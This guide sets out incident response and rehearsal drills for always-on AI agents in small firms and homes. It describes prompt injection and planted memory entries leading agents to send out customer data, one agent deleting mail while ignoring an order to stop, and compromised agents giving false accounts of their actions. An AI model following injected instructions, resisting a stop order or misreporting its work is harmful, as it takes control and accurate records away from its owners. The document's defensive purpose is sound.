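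Microsoft advises recording what the agent normally does and looking for departures, such as a new destination, extra data in a familiar request or an unusual pattern of searches. Small firms rarely have staff for this, but they could set alerts for a few events that should be rare, such as the agent's first message to a new address, a new scheduled job or any change to its behaviour instructions.

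Investigators also need logs. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), consultants at Deloitte Italy, recommend logging at least the prompts, the model's outputs, its tool calls, its searches of stored documents, and the identity of the person or program behind each request. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adds the model version and an identifier that links entries from the same session, which helps when an email plants a false note on Monday and the agent acts on it on Thursday.

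The model's exact output matters because a language model may respond differently to the same text the next time. Investigators can often rerun malware in a laboratory and see the same result, but with an agent they have to reconstruct events from the logs.

Such logs contain private mail and perhaps pasted passwords, so they need restricted access and a deletion date. In its general guidance on AI incidents, Microsoft warns that strong privacy defaults leave investigators with less data, and advises organisations to decide how to balance privacy against investigation before an incident happens. Meghnagi and colleagues imagine a company that discovers an attack three weeks after it began. If the company keeps logs for 14 days, it has lost the first week's logs, including the message that started the attack.

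Logs help only if someone acts on them. The Coalition cites the 2019 theft of data on more than 106 million people from Capital One, a bank that had logs of the intrusion but learned of it from an outsider. An outsider also warned Cline, and nobody acted on the warning for 39 days. Someone therefore needs to check the address where outsiders send security reports, and a home user should read login alerts and unexpected bills with the same care.

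### How this differs from an infected laptop

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project with editors from companies such as Cisco, IBM and Microsoft, published its framework in October 2025, just before OpenClaw appeared. The framework adapts the US standards agency's general advice on incident response to AI systems, and much of it concerns companies that train their own models. Microsoft's guidance is spread over several documents, one of them about OpenClaw. None of these gives a small firm a single ordered procedure for an always-on agent, but the steps they recommend are compatible.

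Many of the steps are the same as for any infected computer. A laptop with an infostealer also needs a clean reinstallation and new passwords, but an agent adds work at each stage.

| Stage | Infected laptop | What an always-on agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Look for a malicious program or a stolen login | Read the emails, web pages and skills the agent processed, since the cause may be ordinary text |
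| Stopping the harm | Disconnect the machine and end its login sessions | Withdraw the agent's standing access at every connected service |
| Cleaning up | Reinstall the operating system | Check memory, behaviour instructions, schedules and consents |
| Assessing the damage | Work out what the intruder read or took | Review everything the agent sent, changed or deleted in its owner's name |

Suppose that, before her firm has isolated anything, the office manager finds that her agent emailed the customer list to an unknown address at 2 am. She doesn't know whether someone stole a token, a malicious email misled the agent, or the agent made a mistake. As with Summer Yue's inbox, it is safest to start by assuming someone has taken over the agent.

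### Finding every agent

The firm needs to know whether any other agent has the same problem, because a colleague's agent may have installed the same skill or read the same email. Some people may have an agent without knowing it, as Cline's users did. TechInformed (2026) reports Microsoft's view that organisations are adopting AI services faster than most security teams can update their plans.

Microsoft recommends searching computers and cloud workloads for OpenClaw under its current and former names. It also suggests looking for skills that appear on very few machines and for outside applications with unusually broad permissions. In June, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for its own Copilot and Azure AI services, in which investigators first establish who used an AI system, when, and through which service. For agents, they also establish how each one is configured, what data it is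 allowed to access, and whether it used that access as expected.

A firm of 40 people can do a simpler version. Its administrator can open the list of connected applications in the mail, chat and file services and ask staff about any unfamiliar ones. Most agents need access to these services to be useful, so they should appear in the list. It would be better to have this list before an incident. Without one, the firm should deal with the known agent before searching for others, since the search could take all day.

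### Copying the evidence or stopping the agent

The published advice differs on what to do next. The Coalition calls for "forensic copies before containment". Microsoft's general guidance puts containment first, then has investigation run alongside it once the harm is under control. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* starts with stopping the gateway, closing it to outside connections and restricting who can message it, and leaves evidence collection until last.

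The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because making a copy takes minutes while an investigation may take days. But an agent can still do damage during the copy. If it were deleting two emails a second, it would delete 1,200 in ten minutes.

Stopping an OpenClaw agent leaves its transcripts, memory, schedules and configuration intact, because they are files on the disk. It erases what was held only in the computer's working memory, such as commands in progress and any malware that never wrote itself to the disk. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the firm may be able to stop it without losing that evidence, since an administrator can cut the machine's network connection, pause it and save its complete state. With a Mac mini, the owner can unplug the network cable or turn off the Wi-Fi, leave the machine on and copy the files to an external drive.

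If harm is continuing, the owner should therefore stop the agent at once, using a control that does not depend on the agent. If the owner has found a strange rule that may have been in the memory file for weeks, the owner usually has time to copy everything before stopping the agent. In the office manager's case, the agent might send another list at any moment, so the firm should disconnect it immediately and then make the copy.

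The copy should include the prompts, outputs, tool logs, memory, behaviour instructions, schedules and installed skills. The firm should also download the access logs from the mail and file services, which an intruder on the agent's host is less likely to have been able to alter. The services may delete these logs after a set period.

Cleaning up hastily damages more evidence than stopping the agent quickly. The Coalition lists resetting an agent's memory as a containment measure, but an owner who resets the memory before copying it may never learn what the false entry was or which email it came from. The copy will contain working credentials until the owner revokes them, so it belongs on an encrypted drive that stays offline.

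### Revoking credentials at each service

Disconnecting the host stops the agent, but someone who has copied its mail token can keep using it from another computer. The firm therefore has to revoke access at each service, working from a machine the agent has never used. It makes sense to start with the mailbox, because an intruder could use it to reset the passwords of eight outside accounts. The cloud account and the code repository, which lead to the customer database, should follow soon after.

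Some services keep an old key working after the customer creates a new one, and changing a password does not always cancel tokens granted earlier. The firm should therefore revoke old credentials as a separate step from issuing new ones, then test each old credential to confirm that it no longer works, as Cline now does. It should not put any replacement on the old host, where an intruder who is still present could copy it.

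The owner also needs to change OpenClaw's own credentials. OpenClaw's *Incident response* begins with the gateway's token or password and continues with the secrets that remote programs use to connect to the gateway. Some of these changes take effect only after a restart, so the owner has to check that they have taken effect.

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend planning for smaller measures as well as a full shutdown. A company that can withdraw an agent's access to one service within minutes may be able to keep the agent's other functions running. This suits a fault in a single tool, such as the invoice checker in Microsoft's example, but not a suspected intruder on the host, who may have copied every credential there.

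### Consents and schedules

Next, the firm has to look for access that does not depend on the old credentials. Consents to outside applications would survive a rebuild of the host and may let those applications obtain new tokens after the password has changed. Microsoft has a separate playbook for malicious and compromised applications, with steps for disabling them. The manager should remove every consent she cannot explain and check the mailbox for forwarding rules, which could keep sending her mail to a stranger.

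OpenClaw and the host's operating system each have their own schedules, and a connected service may also run automated jobs. A reinstallation would remove any jobs on the host, but not any that the agent had set up in the firm's cloud account. The firm can compare the jobs it finds with the agent's logs from the past few weeks to see when each one appeared and what the agent was reading at the time.

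### Rebuilding, and what to restore

Once the firm has its copies, it can erase the host and install a current version of OpenClaw. Cleaning the old installation takes longer and leaves more doubt, because a small configuration change can be as useful to an intruder as malware.

Microsoft distinguishes between backing up the workspace, without credentials, and backing up the whole directory. The full copy makes restoration quicker after a disk failure, but after a compromise it could restore tokens or configuration that an intruder has used or changed. The owner should therefore rebuild from the workspace backup, create new credentials and keep the full copy from the day of the incident only as evidence.

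The workspace contains the agent's memory, so the owner has to decide whether to restore that as well. Starting with an empty memory removes any false facts or planted rules, but it also removes the owner's preferences, notes on current work and any recorded limits, such as the rule Yue's agent saved after deleting her mail. The owner then has to re-enter those limits before reconnecting anything.

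Restoring an old backup is reasonable if the owner can date the first bad entry. Suppose the firm keeps weekly copies of the agent's memory and finds that a false supplier address entered it 17 days ago. The copy from 14 days ago is contaminated, while the one from 21 days ago should be free of that entry. But there may be earlier bad entries. If the logs do not go back far enough to rule them out, the firm should start with an empty memory.

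Under the Coalition's playbook for altered memory, responders delete or relabel the bad records, and reset the agent if those records affected how it plans its work. This keeps more of the memory than starting with an empty one, but the responders have to recognise every bad record. For most owners, it would be safer to start empty and restore only what they have read and can confirm. Preferences and standing facts may fill a page or two, and most daily notes can stay in the archive. Payment details need checking against a source outside the agent, such as a paper invoice or a phone call to a known number.

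The firm should then reconnect services one at a time, starting with read-only access. Microsoft recommends a period of close monitoring after a fix, because a model that passes a test once may behave differently the next time. Meghnagi and colleagues advise repeating a fixed set of tests that covers both attacks and ordinary tasks, since a stricter instruction or a new model can change behaviour that seemed unrelated. Organisations can rehearse these steps in advance.

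### Why an agent should not be its own only auditor

An owner who asks a compromised agent what happened may get a false answer, because the agent relies on memory and instructions that the intruder may have changed. If a planted note lists a stranger's address as a trusted supplier, the agent may report that it sent the customer list to a trusted supplier. The agent can read its logs faster than a person can, but anyone who controls it may also be able to edit the logs before it reads them.

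An agent's explanation is weak evidence even when nobody has interfered with the agent, as with the reply Yue got about her deleted mail. An investigator should check the explanation against records the agent could not write to, such as the mail provider's log.

AI can still do much of the investigation. Bargury reconstructed the Cline attack with an AI tool and an independent archive of GitHub activity, which still held the attacker's bug report after it had disappeared from GitHub. Koi's audit of ClawHub also relied on an agent, and a person checked each finding. In both cases the AI was examining someone else's activity, and there was evidence outside the AI to check.

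Using a second AI system to investigate the first carries its own risks. The Coalition warns that attackers can target AI tools used in forensics and suggests running those tools in an isolated environment. The email that misled the first agent might also mislead the second when it reads the evidence, so the second should have no access to live accounts. Meghnagi and colleagues note that a model's safety training may make it refuse to analyse malicious text, and they advise arranging access to an alternative model beforehand.

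### Telling the people affected

To work out whom to tell, the firm has to ask what the intruder did and what they could have reached, as Meghnagi and colleagues recommend. It may be able to answer the first question from its logs. For the second, it can start with its list of 23 systems and remove those whose own records show no suspicious access. If a system has no records, the firm can't safely assume that nobody entered it.

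In this case the firm should notify the customers on the list first. The operators of the supplier portals and the colleagues whose shared logins were in the chat workspace also need to know, because they may have to change passwords. Anyone who received a message from the agent overnight needs a warning not to act on it. *Agent Behavioral Incident Response Playbook*, an open guide published on GitHub, recommends recalling the agent's messages as well as notifying the recipients. A recall often fails once a message has left the organisation, so the firm should telephone anyone who might be about to make a payment.

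Legal deadlines may already be running. The Coalition notes that all 50 US states have their own breach notification laws and that the EU has several sets of rules, and it advises consulting a lawyer. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, so the firm may have to send its first notice before it knows how the list got out.

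Microsoft advises responders to be explicit about what they know, what they suspect and what they are doing about each. On 11 February, Cline told Khan that all earlier tokens were "revoked and no longer valid", but it had checked only a dashboard and its past releases. Six days later it had to send him a correction. Cline could more accurately have said that it had replaced its tokens, had found no unauthorised releases and was still testing whether the old tokens worked.

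## Testing a response plan before an incident

Cline did not learn that one of its old tokens still worked until someone used it against the company. A firm can find such mistakes earlier by rehearsing its response, but different kinds of rehearsal expose different weaknesses.

In a tabletop exercise, staff may discover that nobody has the authority to shut down the agent, or that two people each expect the other to call the customers. Discussion can't show whether the shutdown works, so the firm also needs a functional drill. According to *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), people need a clear procedure, and training in it, before they can drill it.

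A full simulation runs in real time and involves everyone who would respond. An unannounced one also tests whether anyone notices the attack. In 2023 a team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, imitated foreign government hackers and broke into an unnamed federal agency. Nobody there noticed for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*.

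In 2024, intruders spent three weeks in a federal agency's network before its staff noticed. CISA found that the agency's response plan had no procedure for bringing in outside help. The agency could not give CISA's investigators remote access to its main log system, and a change control board had to approve their monitoring tools. CISA believes a tabletop exercise could have exposed these obstacles. That is plausible, since a facilitator would only have had to ask who would give the investigators access.

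In the other incident, a CISA contractor left dozens of the agency's internal credentials in a public code repository for almost six months. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that after an outsider's warning in May 2026, CISA took more than 48 hours to invalidate many of the important ones. HSToday's *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident* attributes part of the delay to CISA having no playbook for GitHub or cloud services, so it had to write one during the incident. Discussing the plan beforehand might have exposed that gap. But CISA also blames the complexity of its connected systems, and its staff would probably have had to replace some keys to learn how long replacement would take.

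### CISA's AI exercises

In June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies such as Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and OpenAI and from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, according to CISA. The participants worked through how they would share information and coordinate their response to a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system.

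CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which brought in companies that use AI in critical infrastructure and tested a draft playbook for such cooperation. The series also aimed to examine how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and to find weaknesses in their plans. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025 and has released the scenarios for others to use. Its accounts of the exercises do not report how quickly or how well anyone responded.

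### Exercises involving AI agents

Some exercises planned or held in 2026 treat AI mainly as a weapon. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia introduced AI agents into training for offensive operations in November, according to *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026). G7 finance ministers have approved tabletop drills on AI cyberattacks against banks, according to *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026), but the drills have produced no findings yet. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about decisions on a fictional AI system.

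*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends drills for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. The drills should cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its definition of a control incident excludes anything an agent does because of a prompt injection, but an office should rehearse for both control incidents and prompt injections, since they can look the same at first.

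*The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a 90-minute scenario from the small consultancy Synergetic Solutions, is the closest match to an incident with an office agent. An AI support agent at an invented booking company with 35 staff makes 214 changes to the records of 19 customers overnight. The players first suspect a misleading support ticket, then a software flaw, then an update to the language model. An hour in, they learn that someone used the agent's credential from an unfamiliar address before the ticket existed and exported every customer's guest records. This activity is missing from the agent's log, so a team that relied on that log would miss the theft. The consultancy published another scenario in October, *The Edits Nobody Approved* (2026), in which the intruders are other people's AI agents. It gives no results from either scenario.

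SANS, which trains security staff, describes a real attack in July 2026 in which an AI agent issued about 20,000 commands against a company over four days. The company's monitoring raised alerts, but at the wrong severity and over a weekend, so nobody on call received them. The company later had to replace every credential and rebuild a third of its systems. The law firm Allens (2026) describes what appears to be the same incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It reports that the AI tools Hugging Face tried to use for its investigation could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model on its own computers.

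### A two-hour tabletop for the office assistant

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests three tabletop scenarios for organisations that use language models: a prompt injection, a data disclosure and a compromised connector (the link between an assistant and a service such as email). The 40-person firm could combine them in one two-hour session about the office manager's agent as it was set up before the firm isolated it.

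The players are the office manager, the administrator who looks after the firm's computers, the administrator's deputy and the firm's director. A facilitator reads out the facts, and a colleague records the time of each decision. The players keep the response plan open and answer with the people and tools they have that day. The first ten minutes introduce the agent and its six connections. The scenario then begins at nine on a Saturday evening. Each new fact is adapted from a real incident, although no firm is known to have suffered all of these events at once.

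| Minute | New fact | Real incident | Decision, and who makes it | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | An outsider has found the firm's cloud keys in a public code repository. Nine automatic warnings went unanswered. | CISA's leak | Is this an incident, and who needs to come in? Whoever reads the security mailbox | "We'd look at it on Monday." |
| 25 | The agent may have run a stranger's code after reading a message with hidden instructions. | Cline, January | Should the agent stop before anyone knows the cause? Office manager | "We'd find out what happened first." |
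| 40 | The agent is deleting mail and ignores an order to stop. | Summer Yue's inbox | Which control works without the agent? Administrator | "Someone would drive to the office." |
| 55 | The token page is empty, but a stolen token still works. | Cline, February | In what order should the firm revoke credentials, and how will it check each one? Administrator | "The page says they're gone." |
| 70 | The company behind a connected app says an intruder probably took some customers' tokens. | Context.ai | Should the firm disconnect the app before it knows whether it is affected? Director | "We'd wait for them to confirm." |
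| 85 | The AI service helping with the logs refuses to analyse them. | Hugging Face | Who will read the logs, and with what? Administrator | "We'd ask the agent what it did." |
| 100 | An anonymous email claims that its sender holds working credentials. | Cline, February | What should the firm tell customers and the regulator tonight? Director | "We'd say everything has been revoked." |

At minute 25, the players may want to settle on a cause. For a prompt injection, the Isle of Man centre recommends blocking the malicious message and adding human approval; for misuse of an agent's tools, it recommends disabling the tools and replacing the tokens. A team that settled on prompt injection too early could block one message and leave a thief with working tokens. The centre allows an incident to belong to more than one category, so the players should take the stronger measures until they can rule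 out theft from the logs.

The facilitator should ask the administrator to leave the room 40 minutes into the exercise. If the deputy doesn't know where the shutdown control is, the plan works only when the administrator is available.

The decision at minute 70 is harder, because disconnecting the app may stop useful work for customers who were never at risk. A good answer would include what the firm will do by hand in the meantime and when the director will review the decision. A small firm doesn't need its own AI hardware to handle the problem at minute 85, because SANS considers paid access to a backup model sufficient for most organisations. A person can also read the most important logs directly.

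The facilitator spends the last ten minutes listing every answer that assumed a machine or service would behave in a certain way, such as "I'd turn it off from my phone". The firm can then test those answers in drills.

### Four drills on a test agent

The firm should run the drills on a copy of the agent, set up on a spare machine with an empty mailbox, invented documents and credentials that give no access to other systems. A mistake there will not interrupt anyone's work.

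The first drill is to revoke a credential. The administrator uses the test mail token for a harmless request, such as listing the mailbox's folders, and confirms that it works. Otherwise a later refusal might only mean that the request was faulty. The administrator then revokes the token and repeats the request from another computer. If the request still succeeds, the administrator retries at intervals and records when it fails, because some services accept a revoked access token until it expires.

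A team can practise stopping the agent by having a colleague give it a slow, harmless job, such as adding a numbered line to a file every ten seconds. The administrator's deputy then stops it from home without sending it a message. The last line in the file shows when the agent stopped. The team should also restart the machine and wait until after the next scheduled job to check that the agent does not start again by itself.

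To test whether a day can be reconstructed from logs, a colleague gives the agent 20 ordinary tasks and keeps a private list, then uses the agent's test token from another computer to create one calendar entry. The next day, an investigator who hasn't seen the list writes a timeline from the logs. If the timeline includes the tasks but not the calendar entry, the investigator probably checked only the agent's own records, not the calendar service's. The Isle of Man centre recommends logging whether anyone approved each tool call, and any change to the agent's permissions.

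The last drill is a rebuild from backup. A week beforehand, a colleague adds a harmless false sentence to the agent's memory, such as "The office closes at noon on Tuesdays." The responders know only that the memory contains something false. They erase the test machine, install a current version of the agent, issue new credentials and decide which saved memory to restore. They succeed if the agent can complete a fixed set of ordinary tasks and its memory no longer contains the false sentence.

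A test agent won't reveal every problem. Connections among live systems made CISA's keys slow to replace, so the firm should also replace its real credentials once or twice a year, at a quiet time. With the director's agreement, a colleague can also run a small unannounced simulation by sending a harmless report to the firm's security address on a Saturday evening, waiting for a reply, and then explaining that it was a test.

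### Passing the discussion and failing the drill

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends measuring response times in technical drills. For an always-on agent, four measures cover most of what the firm needs to know:

- The time to list all agents starts when someone asks for the list and ends when the administrator has checked it against the applications connected to the firm's mail, chat and file services.
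- The time to stop an agent runs from the decision to the agent's last action, which may be some time after someone presses the button.
- The share of credentials confirmed dead is the number that a service has refused in a test, divided by all the credentials on the list. A credential that nobody has tested counts as live.
- The time to a clean rebuild runs from erasing the machine until the new agent has passed its checks.

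The table gives an invented result for the firm. The targets are starting points, and a firm can set its own based on how much damage it could tolerate.

| Measure | Target | Answer in the tabletop | Result in the drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all agents | 1 hour | 3 agents, in 10 minutes | 4 agents, in 95 minutes |
| Stop one agent | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Credentials confirmed dead | 100% | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 (75%) |
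| Clean rebuild | 8 working hours | Half a day | 11 working hours |

In the tabletop exercise, the players knew who would do what, and their answers matched the plan. The drills failed for ordinary reasons. A sales assistant had connected an agent during a free trial and forgotten about it. The deputy needed a login code to shut down the test machine from home, but the code went to a phone in the office. Two of the 12 credentials still worked after the administrator had revoked them, and nobody knew how to test a third. The first backup the responders chose contained the false sentence, so they had to restart the rebuild.

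At two deletions a second, the agent would delete 240 emails in two minutes and 3,120 in 26 minutes. The firm can easily fix the most serious problem by sending the login code to a phone that the deputy carries. It should then repeat the drill with a different person, because one fast response may only show that the first person has learned the steps.

The Coalition recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, which is probably too many for a firm of 40 people. One a year, with a short drill every quarter, would be a better use of the same hours. A firm that can spare only one afternoon should practise stopping the agent and revoking its credentials, then discuss who would tell the customers.

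### How well exercises work

There is very little evidence that exercises improve the response to a real incident, and even less for incidents involving agents. CISA's claim that a tabletop would have helped the federal agency is reasonable, but it concerns one case and can't be checked. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) concludes that a large national exercise strengthened preparedness, but bases this on observation and participants' questionnaires. Participants may feel better prepared after an exercise without responding any faster to the next incident. SANS sells courses in the skills it says organisations lack, and Synergetic Solutions offers to run its scenarios for a fee.

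Even a comparison of real incidents could mislead, because organisations that hold regular exercises probably also have more security staff and better logs. A convincing study would need to follow similar organisations, with and without rehearsals, through similar incidents.

A drill can show directly that a procedure is faulty, whatever the general value of exercises. For example, a revoked token may still work on the test system. A successful drill is weaker evidence that the procedure works, because the responders knew it was coming, were probably rested, and had nobody working against them. The firm should expect a real response to take longer.

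### A test for a household

A household can do most of this in about an hour, without a second machine. The owner of an agent running on a Mac mini could start by listing every account the agent can use, then compare that list with the connected applications shown in their mail and other accounts. They should remove any application they can't explain.

The owner should then leave the house and try to stop the agent from a phone, without messaging it. They can also use the phone to withdraw the agent's access to the mailbox. Back at home, they start the agent again and ask it to summarise the latest email. If it can, the withdrawal did not work. Someone else in the household should be able to stop the agent and withdraw its access using instructions written on a card, since the owner may be on a plane when the agent misbehaves.

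For the log test, the owner can pick a day from the previous week and try to reconstruct what the agent sent, moved or deleted, using both the agent's records and the mail provider's. Once a year, they could restore the agent's saved workspace to a new virtual machine or a spare computer, without its old credentials. They would then read the memory files before letting the agent use them. The only numbers worth recording are how many minutes it took to stop the agent and how many of its accounts the owner had forgotten. The owner should repeat the stop test whenever the agent gains access to another account.
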